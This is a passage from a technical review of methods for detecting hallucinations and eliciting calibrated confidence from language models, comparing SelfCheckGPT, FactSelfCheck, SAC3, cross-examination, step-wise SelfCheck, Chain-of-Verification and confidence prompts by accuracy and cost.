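| Yes/No prompt, Wikipedia | 93.59 | 65.26 | 73.11 | 85.90 |
| NLI, 20 samples | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| NLI, Wikipedia | 91.18 | 48.14 | 71.61 | 78.84 |
| Word counts, 20 samples | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
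| Word counts, Wikipedia | 80.43 | 31.47 | 40.53 | 28.67 |

GPT-3's samples were about as useful as Wikipedia for finding sentences with any error. Wikipedia was clearly better for the other tasks, at least with the Yes/No prompt and NLI. The word-count method did much worse with Wikipedia, because one paragraph contains too few words to estimate how common each one is.

Even with the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article as evidence instead of samples, the Yes/No prompt scored only 65.26 on the harder task, so the samples were not the only problem. An opening paragraph leaves out many true details, and a Yes/No answer doesn't show how much of a sentence is wrong.

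Checking a sentence against a reference text also takes only one comparison instead of 20. When a reliable reference is available, using it takes less computation and is more accurate, so samples are most useful for subjects without one.

### Which model should judge

The best results in the 2023 experiment did not come from a model checking itself. GPT-3 wrote the passages and the samples, but ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) judged them. To measure the difference, Manakul and colleagues had both models judge the same four samples per passage:

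| Judge | Samples | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20 | 78.32 |
| ChatGPT | 4 | 76.47 |
| GPT-3 | 4 | 73.11 |

GPT-3 could check its own text reasonably well. With 4 samples, its correlation came close to the 74.14 that the NLI method reached with 20. ChatGPT was somewhat better and cost a tenth as much per token.

The two judges gave the same verdict in 82% of 7,632 comparisons. When they disagreed, one judge was more lenient in 1,038 cases and the other in 367. Switching judges can therefore move the average hallucination score by about 0.09, even with the same passages and samples, so anyone who switches should reset the threshold.

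The judge also has to be capable enough. In early trials, Manakul and colleagues found that LLaMA and a smaller version of GPT-3 couldn't do the task effectively. Small models have improved a lot since then. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) ran the Yes/No method on the WikiBio passages with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two open models that fit on a single graphics card. The areas under the precision-recall curve were 0.92 and 0.90, close to ChatGPT's 0.93. A newer judge may have been trained on some of the facts about these people, which could raise its score independently of the samples.

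Even smaller models may not be good enough. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested detection methods on answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, running everything on one modest graphics card. In one method, a separate judge checked each claim against the question's context and general knowledge, but its scores were nearly the same for right and wrong answers. That task differs from comparing a sentence with a sample, but the result is a good reason to try a small judge on some labelled examples first.

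### What the checks cost

The whole dataset requires 38,160 judge calls, or about 160 per passage. Manakul and colleagues estimated the cost at about $200 with GPT-3 (84 cents per passage) and $20 with ChatGPT (8 cents per passage). Because of the cost, they tested GPT-3 as a judge with only four samples. Prices have changed since 2023, so token counts are a better guide to current costs.

At ChatGPT's price of $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, the estimate implies about 260 tokens per call. Each call has to include an entire sample to check one sentence, so the judge processes about 42,000 tokens to check a 185-token passage. Writing all 20 samples takes about 3,700 tokens.

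| Setup | Tokens written for samples | Tokens read by the judge | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No prompt, 20 samples | 3,700 | 42,000 | 78.32 |
| Yes/No prompt, 4 samples | 740 | 8,400 | 76.47 |
| NLI, 20 samples | 3,700 | none | 74.14 |
| Word counts, 20 samples | 3,700 | none | 64.71 |

**NLI** replaces the judge calls with a small classifier that runs locally. Bouchard and colleagues report that sentence scoring takes about 50 comparisons per response, and that a dataset of 400 or 500 responses takes about half an hour on one NVIDIA T4, an inexpensive data-centre card. At that speed, 160 comparisons would take less than 15 seconds. Manakul and colleagues considered NLI the most practical of their methods. It suits anyone who wants to flag every doubtful sentence in many responses, since it scored less than one point below the Yes/No prompt on that task. It scored eight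 points below the prompt at picking out wholly invented sentences.

NLI can cost more than a Yes/No judge if it uses more samples, because the samples cost money too. If a provider charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, four samples with a Yes/No judge cost about a third less than 20 samples with NLI. The four samples with the judge also gave a slightly better correlation in the 2023 experiment. For a tight budget, NLI with about five samples is the obvious combination to try first.

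More elaborate comparisons may not be worth the extra computation. Bouchard and colleagues also tried matching each sentence with the closest sentence in every sample, as one version of LUQ does. This took five times as many comparisons, but the best AUROC was lower for all five models on biographies and at most 0.01 higher on science and geography questions.

**Word counts** need almost no computation beyond generating the samples. Despite their simplicity, they had a higher passage correlation on the GPT-3 passages than BERTScore, multiple-choice questions or GPT-3's token probabilities. They make sense when the samples already exist, or when someone runs the model on their own hardware and can easily draw many. They are a poor choice when there are only a few samples.

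The settings also matter. Scoring a sentence by its rarest word gave a correlation of 64.71, while averaging over its words gave 40.68. When three-word runs replaced single words, the correlation rose to 62.21 for averaging but fell to 57.34 for scoring by the rarest run.

**Multiple-choice questions** are hard to recommend because they are slow. In tests by Gupta and colleagues with Llama-3.1-8B, this method took 58.9 seconds per question, compared with 13.4 for the Yes/No prompt, and was less accurate on all four datasets. In the 2023 experiment, the Bayesian formula alone slightly lowered the passage correlation, from 57.39 to 56.43, but adding the answerability weights raised it to 61.07.

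Sampling can also take less computation. Repeated responses to one prompt share a lot of text, and *Decoding Memories* (2025) describes a way to reuse the repeated parts instead of computing them again. With this technique, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC rose in six of eight combinations of model and dataset and fell in the other two, by 0.01 and 0.04. Lower temperatures allow more reuse because the responses are more alike, and *Decoding Memories* uses 0.8 as a compromise. The method has to store more of the model's intermediate results, so it mainly suits people who host the model themselves.

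### Adding a second model's answers

A second model can answer the question itself as well as judge the samples. Its answer may expose a false date that the first model repeats in every sample.

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated how much methods that don't use a second model could still improve. They drew 10 samples per question, measured how far each pair agreed, and trained a neural network to predict from those measurements whether the main response was wrong. They used the network's performance as an estimate of the best result any formula could get from the same information. The best existing formulas were already very close to it, which suggests that combining the same agreement scores differently would not help much.

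Adding a second model's answers improved detection. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC averaged about 0.1 on two sets of short questions and 0.07 on a third. A weaker second model could also improve detection for a stronger one, although it worked best when consulted on only some of the questions.

A second model with ten times as many parameters as the first adds about ten times the original computation. To limit this, Xue and colleagues accept a response if the first model's samples agree strongly, flag it if they disagree strongly, and consult the second model only when agreement falls in between. Keeping 95% of the gain still meant consulting the second model on 72% to 87% of questions, so the saving in computation was modest. Keeping 70% of the gain meant consulting it on 40% to 49%. Setting the two cut-offs requires labelled examples.

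To save money, Cherif chose a detection method for each question according to its predicted risk, sending 40% of questions to a cheap NLI check. Costs fell by a factor of about 1.7, but AUROC dropped from 0.688 to 0.634. Guessing scores 0.5, so the drop erased more than a quarter of the advantage over guessing.

These two studies used question-answering datasets. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) applied the idea to finding errors within a response. Its system compares the response with several models' answers to reworded versions of the prompt. On the FELM dataset, the system raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 6% to 39% over existing methods. That gain reflects both the rewording and the additional models.

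## How to check single facts, reworded questions and reasoning steps

SelfCheckGPT's sentence scores don't show which part of a sentence is wrong. All its samples answer the same prompt, so an error caused by the wording of a question can appear in every sample. The method is also poorly suited to mathematical solutions, because another sample may solve the problem differently. Researchers have addressed these weaknesses by adding stages to the basic check, but each stage needs more model calls and can introduce new errors.

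### Scoring one fact at a time

*FactSelfCheck* breaks a response into triples, which consist of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A set of triples forms a knowledge graph. The extraction has three stages:

1. A model lists the entities in the response, such as people and clubs.
2. It lists the types of relation between them.
3. It writes the triples for each sentence, using both lists and the full response as context.

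The text version of the method then prompts a model to check whether each sample supports each fact. The fact's hallucination score is the share of "no" answers, excluding unclear replies.

The graph versions first turn every sample into triples too. The extraction prompt includes the entities and relations from the main response, so that the same fact is likely to come out in the same form. The simplest score for a fact $f$ is then the share of the $N$ sample graphs $KG_n$ that don't contain it:

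$$H(f) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\{f \in KG_n\}$$

Another version asks a model whether each sample's graph supports the fact, which allows for differences in wording.

One of the GPT-3 biographies describes Kenan Hasagić as a Bosnian footballer, born on 28 April 1988, who plays in midfield for Željezničar in the Bosnian Premier League. According to the Wikipedia text in the dataset, he is a Bosnian goalkeeper, born on 1 February 1980, who plays for Balıkesirspor. SelfCheckGPT gives the sentence a score of 1.0, the worst possible. The text version of *FactSelfCheck* shows which parts are doubtful:

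| Fact in the sentence | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 28 April 1988 | 1.00 | No |
| Current club is Željezničar | 0.85 | No |
| Plays as a midfielder | 0.55 | No |
| Plays in the Bosnian Premier League | 0.45 | No |
| Professional footballer | 0.20 | Yes |
| Bosnian | 0.00 | Yes |

To test the method on all 238 biographies, the researchers had GPT-4o compare 5,488 extracted facts with Wikipedia. They derived SelfCheckGPT's score for each fact from the sentences that contained it. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding false facts or sentences, multiplied by 100. FavaMultiSamples contains 460 responses to more varied questions. *FactSelfCheck* gives each sentence the score of its most doubtful fact. The call counts are for a typical biography with 8 sentences, 23 facts and 20 existing samples.

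| Method | Model calls | Facts, biographies | Sentences, biographies | Sentences, FavaMultiSamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | – | 67.51 | 72.96 | 21.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Yes/No prompt | 160 | 86.18 | 93.60 | 46.91 |
| *FactSelfCheck*, text | 470 | 93.41 | 92.45 | 42.80 |
| *FactSelfCheck*, graphs compared by a model | 490 | 92.25 | 91.82 | 40.63 |
| *FactSelfCheck*, exact matches between graphs | 30 | 87.99 | 88.48 | 48.52 |

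Splitting sentences into facts clearly helps to judge facts, but not necessarily sentences. Most of the benefit comes from clearing true facts. At the thresholds the researchers chose, both SelfCheckGPT and the text version caught about 95% of the false facts. SelfCheckGPT cleared only 32% of the true ones, compared with 53% for the text version. (The researchers chose the thresholds on the same data, so both methods would probably do somewhat worse on new text.)

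The text version takes about three times as much computation as SelfCheckGPT because it compares every fact with every sample. Exact matching needs far fewer calls, although each call must generate a whole graph. It was best at finding false sentences in FavaMultiSamples but worse than SelfCheckGPT at finding accurate ones, scoring 80.21 against 88.39.

Fact scores may also help a model correct its text. In one test, GPT-4o corrected the biographies from memory, and then checked the new sentences against Wikipedia. Without hints, 23% of sentences were factual. A list of suspicious sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspicious facts raised it to 31%. The paper reports these as relative gains of 10.6% and 35.5%. This supports the claim that specific hints are more useful, but 64% of the sentences were still false even with the list of facts. If a model doesn't know a footballer's birthday,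 telling it that the date is wrong won't help it supply the right one.

Extraction can also change what a sentence claims. The Hasagić biography also states that he started his career at Željezničar, but the extracted triple gives Željezničar as his current club, so the score of 0.85 doesn't apply to the original claim. Another sentence credits him with over 200 appearances for the club, but the triple leaves out the number. If the samples had all agreed that he played for Željezničar, the triple would have received a good score even though the number of appearances was never checked.

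Extraction found no facts in 1.15% of sentences in the biographies and 6.08% in FavaMultiSamples, and those sentences received a default score of 0.5. It's worth reading a few dozen extracted facts next to their sentences before relying on the scores.

### Rewording the question

Comparing smaller units doesn't help when every sample contains the same error. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, "Is 3691 a prime number?" It wrongly answered no, giving 7 and 13 as factors. Two more samples also answered no, although one gave 7 and 19 instead. A check that compares only the yes-or-no answers would find complete agreement.

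The researchers then asked the question in three other ways, including "Is the number 3691 prime?" and "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" GPT-3.5 answered yes each time. All three answers contradicted the main response, so its hallucination score rose from 0 to 1.

SAC3 automates this process:

1. A model writes $k$ questions with the same meaning as the original.
2. Another prompt asks whether each new question really is equivalent, and the software discards those that aren't.
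3. The model that wrote the main response answers each remaining question.
4. A judge model compares each new question and answer with the original pair.

The judge needs to see the questions because opposite answers can mean the same thing. "No" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" If $x_0$ and $s_0$ are the original question and answer, and the model answers each rewording $x_j$ once with $s_j$, the score is

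$$Z_Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} C\big((x_0,s_0),(x_j,s_j)\big),$$

where $C$ is 0 if the pairs are equivalent and 1 if they aren't.

SAC3 can also put the original question and the rewordings to a second model. This produces two more scores, $Z_M$ and $Z_{QM}$, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much they count:

$$Z_{\text{all}} = Z_Q + \lambda(Z_M + Z_{QM})$$

With the default $\lambda = 1$, the total can reach 3, so we must divide it by 3 and subtract the result from 1 to get a confidence.

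Zhang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5's answers to two sets of 250 general questions and graded the answers by hand. The second model was the open Guanaco-33B. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, 10 samples | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| 10 rewordings | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Second model only | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rewordings and second model | 0.870 | 0.772 |

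Rewording helped on both sets, but whether the second model helped depended on the questions. On a set of false answers about US senators, rewording alone caught 97.0% of the errors, and adding Guanaco-33B lowered the share to 85.6%. Guanaco-33B had refused many of the questions for lack of information.

The paper also reports near-perfect results on yes/no questions. For prime numbers, AUROC rose from 0.659 to 0.994. But every number in that set was prime, and the false answers were all versions of "no". A model that answered yes to every rewording would have done just as well, so the test can't show whether rewording helped the model recognize primes. The results for general questions are better evidence.

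In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared rewording a question with resampling answers to the same wording, using the same number of answers for each method. They used how widely GPT-3.5's answers varied to predict errors on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets.

| Answers per question | TriviaQA AUROC | Natural Questions AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, 6 samples | 0.790 | 0.668 |
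| Six wordings, 1 sample each | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| One wording, 12 samples | 0.835 | 0.692 |

Six rewordings did slightly better than twice as many samples with one wording, but the benefit depends on the model. With 12 answers per TriviaQA question, using six wordings instead of one raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. Cox and colleagues suggest that training a model to be a chatbot may make it more sensitive to wording.

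Rewording can also hide uncertainty when a question is ambiguous. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When did the team win the championship?", which doesn't name the team. A model that rewords this question may settle on one team, and the answers will then agree more than they should. If the main response was about another team, the answers to the rewordings may instead count against a correct answer. The equivalence check may miss both problems, because each rewording is a reasonable reading of the original.

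Chen and colleagues measured this effect on ambiguous questions about images. When a model paraphrased the questions freely, its answers varied less than when it answered the original question repeatedly. The AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.637 with free paraphrases and 0.708 with small changes to individual words. Paraphrases can also drift in meaning or be too similar to each other, which *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lists as risks of its own method.

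With 10 rewordings, SAC3 takes about 31 model calls: one to write the questions, then 10 each to check them, answer them and compare the answers. Drawing 10 ordinary samples and making 10 comparisons takes 20 calls. Using the second model adds about 22 calls. Zhang and colleagues found that the gains shrank after five rewordings, and they recommended two to four for practical use.

### Cross-examining a claim

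Questions about related facts can also expose an error that a model repeats. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one model acts as an examiner and questions the model that made a claim. For the claim that Hera is the Greek god of marriage, the questions include who the god of marriage is and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns, and then decides whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both roles.

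With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, cross-examination detected false claims on the PopQA dataset with an F1 score of 85.4, compared with 65.2 for the best alternative. The alternatives were simple prompts, such as asking the model whether it was sure, so the test doesn't show that cross-examination is better than drawing samples.

Each examination involved six or seven questions on average, and running three examinations triples the computation. The examiner failed to give a clear verdict for 9% to 15% of claims, which the method counted as rejections. Cross-examination also fails when a model's wrong answers are consistent with each other. One false claim was that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six), and the model repeated the error when answering the examiner. In a manual analysis of 96 examinations, Cohen and colleagues found wrong answers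 to the examiner's questions in about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim.

### Checking each step of a solution

In mathematics, comparing samples often checks only the final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that scores computed over complete responses make it hard to separate the quality of the reasoning from agreement on the result. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) instead checks each step of a solution by having a model redo it and comparing the result with the original. Despite the similar name, SelfCheck is not a version of SelfCheckGPT.

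One of their examples asks for the area inside the curve formed by all complex numbers $z$ for which the real part of $1/z$ is $1/6$. The solution correctly reaches $6x = x^2 + y^2$ in step 4. Step 5 then completes the square and gets $(x - \tfrac{3}{2})^2 + y^2 = \tfrac{9}{4}$, which leads to a final answer of $9\pi/4$. SelfCheck examines step 5 in four stages, each with a separate prompt:

1. **Target extraction.** The model describes what the step is trying to do. Here, it completes the square to put the equation in the standard form of a circle.
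2. **Information collection.** The model picks out the earlier steps and parts of the question that the step depends on. Here, it needs only step 4.
3. **Regeneration.** The model receives the target and the selected information, but not the original step. It gets $(x-3)^2 + y^2 = 9$, which is correct.
4. **Comparison.** The model compares the two versions and decides whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related. Here, it contradicts the original.

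The third stage is meant to keep the model from simply agreeing with its earlier work. The first-stage prompt tells the model to write one short sentence and not to copy the steps, since a detailed target could pass on an error.

SelfCheck then counts the contradictions, $n_c$, and the "not directly related" verdicts, $n_u$, across all steps. The confidence in the solution is

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(n_c + 0.3\,n_u)}.$$

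A solution with no failed checks gets a score of 1. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54 and two lower it to 0.24, while a single unrelated verdict lowers it to 0.85. Supporting verdicts don't raise the score, because having more steps doesn't in itself make a solution more likely to be right.

These numbers serve as weights in a vote. Suppose three solutions to the problem above give two different answers:

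| Solution | Final answer | Contradictions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9\pi/4$ | 1 | 0.54 |
| B | $9\pi/4$ | 2 | 0.24 |
| C | $9\pi$ | 0 | 1.00 |

An ordinary majority vote would choose $9\pi/4$. The weighted vote chooses $9\pi$, the correct answer, by 1.00 to 0.78.

Miao and colleagues tested this with two solutions per question on three sets of mathematics problems. When the two solutions disagree, majority voting amounts to picking one at random.

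| Dataset | Model that solved the problems | Model that checked them | Majority vote | SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| MathQA | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 59.2% | 64.6% |
| MathQA | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 78.3% | 80.9% |
| MathQA | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| MATH | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 35.8% | 38.0% |
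| MATH | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 47.9% | 51.3% |
| MATH | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 47.9% | 48.9% |

The gains look small partly because checking matters only when one solution is right and the other is wrong. This happened for 26.4% of the MathQA questions with GPT-3.5, and the figures imply that SelfCheck chose the right solution about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 sometimes checked GPT-4's work better than GPT-4 did, possibly because two different models are less likely to make the same mistake.

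Simpler checks were less accurate than the full method on 100 MathQA questions. When GPT-3.5 checked the whole solution at once, its verification accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions) was 55.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Checking each step with one prompt gave 57.2%, and the full method gave 66.7%. Most of the improvement over the single prompt didn't require redoing the step. Accuracy was 63.1% when the model was given only the relevant information and checked directly for grounding, reasoning and calculation errors. With only 100 questions, the remaining difference is weak evidence that redoing the step helps.

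The method uses four calls per step, so an eight-step solution takes 32 calls and ten such solutions take 320. Drawing more solutions takes fewer calls than checking them, but on the same 100 questions, majority voting stopped improving at about nine solutions and never matched SelfCheck.

Each stage can also fail. If the model misunderstands the target or leaves out a necessary condition, it may solve a different problem and contradict a correct step. The check may also label a correct step "unrelated" when an equation can be simplified in several valid ways. Such errors add up in long solutions. If the check wrongly contradicted 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct eight-step solution would have no false contradictions 66% of the time, but a 20-step solution only 36% of the time. Confidence is therefore best calibrated on solutions of similar length.

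### Asking checking questions to revise an answer

Chain-of-Verification resembles these methods but produces a revised answer instead of a score. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) have a model write a draft, plan questions that would test the draft's claims, answer them, and then rewrite the draft. In one example, a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. The model generates a question about where Clinton was born, answers Chicago, and removes her from the list.

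The model may repeat its errors if the draft is in the prompt when it answers the questions. The "factored" version prevents this by putting each question in a separate prompt without the draft. A further version, "factor+revise", adds a prompt for comparing each answer with the draft before the rewrite. The researchers tested all the versions on biographies written by Llama 65B, using an automatic grader that measures the share of correct facts.

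| Version | Correct facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions and answers in one prompt | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 |

These averages imply that factor+revise cut false facts per biography from about 7.3 to 3.5, while true facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. Lists of people with a certain profession and birthplace lost a larger share of their correct answers. On these lists, the two-step version, which answers all the questions in one prompt without the draft, cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

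The method works because a model can often correctly answer a direct question about something it got wrong in a longer response. Only about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's original lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. On a harder set of lists, the factored version had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

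If one prompt plans eight questions, the factored version takes 11 calls in total and factor+revise takes 19. The checks still depend on what the model knows, so in specialized fields they may confirm an incorrect draft, as *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns. Someone who wants a score could stop before the rewrite and count the answers that contradict the draft, though Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't test such a score.

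## Whether to ask for confidence with the answer, in a second turn or in a new session

A pipeline can prompt the model for a stated confidence instead of comparing samples. The request can go in the same message as the question, in a follow-up message, or in a new conversation that includes the answer but doesn't identify who wrote it. These placements can produce quite different scores for the same answer, and no placement has worked best in every experiment.

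### Four places to ask

The table shows four ways to ask about the earlier false claim that an octahedron has eight vertices.

| Placement | Example prompt | What the model has in view |
|---|---|---|
| One message | "How many vertices does an octahedron have? Give your answer and the probability that it is correct." | The question and the answer it has just written |
| Second turn | After the reply: "What is the probability that your answer is correct?" | The whole conversation, with the answer marked as the model's own |
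| New session | "Question: How many vertices does an octahedron have? Possible answer: 8. How likely is this answer to be correct?" | The question and the answer, with no sign of its author |
| P(True) | "Question: How many vertices does an octahedron have? Proposed answer: 8. Is the proposed answer (A) True or (B) False?" | The same as in a new session, but the model can only choose a label |

Asking for the answer and the confidence in **one message** is called *one-stage elicitation*. The request for confidence is already in the prompt when the model writes its answer, so it may affect the answer as well as the score. The order within the reply also matters. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training models to state confidence, distinguishes a score given before the answer, which can only describe how likely the model is to solve the question, from one given afterwards, which can describe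 the particular answer. Putting the score first can save computation. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), a model trained to do this gave its score after about 10 tokens, instead of hundreds or thousands, and its scores ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as those from answer-first methods.

*Two-stage elicitation* usually asks for confidence in **a second turn**. The model answers before anyone mentions confidence. The follow-up question then refers to "your answer", which the chat format marks as the model's own message.

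Xiong and colleagues use the term *self-probing* for asking about confidence in **a new session**. The prompt writer decides what to carry over. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes a related procedure that passes both the model's full reasoning and its answer into a new turn. A separate prompt can also tell the model that it wrote the answer, as the one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does with the label "Your previous answer".

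**P(True)** replaces the written number with the probability that the model gives to "True" as its next token. Someone who can't see token probabilities can estimate this one by asking the question repeatedly and counting the "True" replies, but the estimate is imprecise. If the real probability is 0.5, ten replies give a standard error of 0.16.

A language model's internal state depends only on the text in its context. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, note that showing the model an answer again in exactly the same context recreates the state it had when writing that answer. A new session can therefore change the confidence score only by changing the text, for example by attaching a different role to the answer, rewording the question, or leaving out earlier messages.

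### One message or a second turn

Tian and colleagues compared one-stage and two-stage elicitation on GPT-3.5. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA. They separately prompted GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to check whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

The one-stage prompt asked for the best guess and the probability that it was correct. The two-stage version asked for only the guess, and then for the probability in a second round of dialogue. Other versions asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and took the guess with the highest probability as the main response. The table gives the ECE, with the value after temperature scaling in brackets. (Their definition of ECE differs from the usual one, so these values are best compared with each other.)

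| Guesses | Placement | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One message | 0.068 (0.076) | 0.234 (0.084) | 0.389 (0.256) |
| 1 | Second turn | 0.131 (0.099) | 0.340 (0.203) | 0.431 (0.245) |
| 2 | One message | 0.050 (0.053) | 0.132 (0.050) | 0.361 (0.115) |
| 2 | Second turn | 0.047 (0.045) | 0.169 (0.040) | 0.395 (0.101) |
| 4 | One message | 0.054 (0.057) | 0.065 (0.051) | 0.203 (0.189) |
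| 4 | Second turn | 0.050 (0.051) | 0.130 (0.046) | 0.270 (0.156) |

With one guess, asking for confidence in a second turn nearly doubled the error on TriviaQA and raised it by almost half on SciQ. With two guesses, the difference disappeared on TriviaQA and shrank from 0.106 to 0.037 on SciQ, so the effect of a second turn depends on the number of guesses requested. On TruthfulQA, however, the second turn was worse by 0.042 with one guess, 0.034 with two and 0.067 with four.

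The number of guesses often mattered more than the placement of the confidence question. In the second-turn setup, asking for two guesses instead of one cut the error from 0.131 to 0.047 on TriviaQA and from 0.340 to 0.169 on SciQ. This may be because a model with only one answer has nothing to compare it with. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improved when the prompt also showed several of the model's other samples.

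After temperature scaling (the bracketed values), asking for confidence in a second turn gave a slightly lower ECE than asking in one message on all three datasets when the model gave two or four guesses. Most of the second turn's disadvantage before scaling in those cases was general overconfidence, which a single fitted parameter could remove. With one guess on SciQ, a large gap remained after scaling (0.203 against 0.084), so general overconfidence did not fully explain the difference there.

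This experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from timing. The one-stage and two-stage prompts ask for the answer in different words, so they may produce different answers with different accuracy. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that studies which change the prompt usually also change the answer being scored. Tian and colleagues tested the second turn on only one model, and they list sensitivity to these prompts as an open problem.

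### What P(True) adds

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on models of up to 52 billion parameters, most without chat training. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic and programming. Larger models were better at separating their correct answers from their wrong ones. Calibration was good when the prompt included examples of other questions with proposed answers and verdicts, but weaker without them. More examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC.

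Tian and colleagues got much worse results when they asked GPT-3.5 without examples and estimated the probability from repeated replies. The ECE was 0.164 on TriviaQA, 0.312 on SciQ and 0.470 on TruthfulQA. Temperature scaling barely changed these values, which suggests the model gave the same label nearly every time. If all ten replies are "True", the estimated probability is exactly 1, which temperature scaling can't change.

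These results may not contradict each other, because the models, prompts and ways of measuring the probability all differed. They suggest that P(True) is a poor choice for a chat model if the user can't see token probabilities and has no examples to put in the prompt. Asking for a number takes one reply and allows finer distinctions.

### When a second prompt worked better

Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*, found that asking for confidence in a separate prompt gave better scores than asking for it with the answer. They had GPT-4 judge short political statements from the LIAR dataset. The model wrote an analysis and rated each statement's truthfulness from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted the rating into a verdict of true or false.

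The one-step version used a single prompt for the analysis, the truth rating and the certainty rating. The two-step version used one prompt for the analysis and truth rating and a second for the certainty rating. The second prompt included the statement and the first prompt's output under the heading "Proposed answer".

| Prompt | Accuracy of the verdicts | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 63.94% | 0.313 | 0.355 |
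| Two steps | 65.96% | 0.260 | 0.319 |

This result goes in the opposite direction from Tian and colleagues' one-guess result, but the two studies tested different things. The second prompt here presents a proposed answer afresh instead of asking about "your answer" in an ongoing conversation, so it is closer to a new session than to a second turn. It also includes a written analysis, while GPT-3.5 had only its short guess to go on. The models and tasks differ too.

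The improvement was also modest in absolute terms, since both Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. The two-step rating was somewhat informative, since verdicts rated above 50 were right 68.6% of the time and those rated below 50 only 52.1%. Most ratings were between 70 and 90 with both prompts.

The prompts ask the model to rate its "uncertainty" on a scale where 0 means definitely uncertain and 100 means definitely certain, so the result is a confidence score despite its name. A model that takes the word "uncertainty" literally could reverse the scale.

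Rivera and colleagues also compared scales for the truth rating, which is the model's answer rather than its confidence in that answer. The 0–100 scale gave 66.98% accuracy on the true-or-false verdicts, compared with 65.50% for a six-point scale from a fact-checking site. A choice between correct, incorrect and somewhere in between gave only 40%. When the model had to match the original six labels, accuracy was below 29% with both numerical scales. The researchers suspect that those labels are too subjective.

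Because the answer is a number, repeated samples can show doubt in two ways: they can disagree, or they can stay near the middle of the scale. The method that worked best in the study, SampleAvgDev, averages the distance of $k$ sampled ratings $a_i$ from 50:

$$\text{SampleAvgDev} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |a_i - 50|$$

This formula uses samples but doesn't really measure their agreement. Ratings of 20 and 80 support opposite verdicts, yet their average distance from 50 is 30, the same as for two ratings of 80. With ten samples, the method had an ECE of 0.139. An adaptation of SelfCheckGPT had an ECE of 0.179. It counted samples with exactly the same rating as the main response, which is a strict test on a scale with 101 values.

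The researchers then combined the sample score with the two-step certainty rating:

$$U_{\text{hybrid}} = \alpha\, U_{\text{samples}} + (1-\alpha)\, U_{\text{stated}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ was chosen by cross-validation, which fits it on part of the data and tests it on the rest. For SampleAvgDev, the best weight was 0.9, so the stated confidence made up only a tenth of the combined score, and the ECE fell to 0.076.

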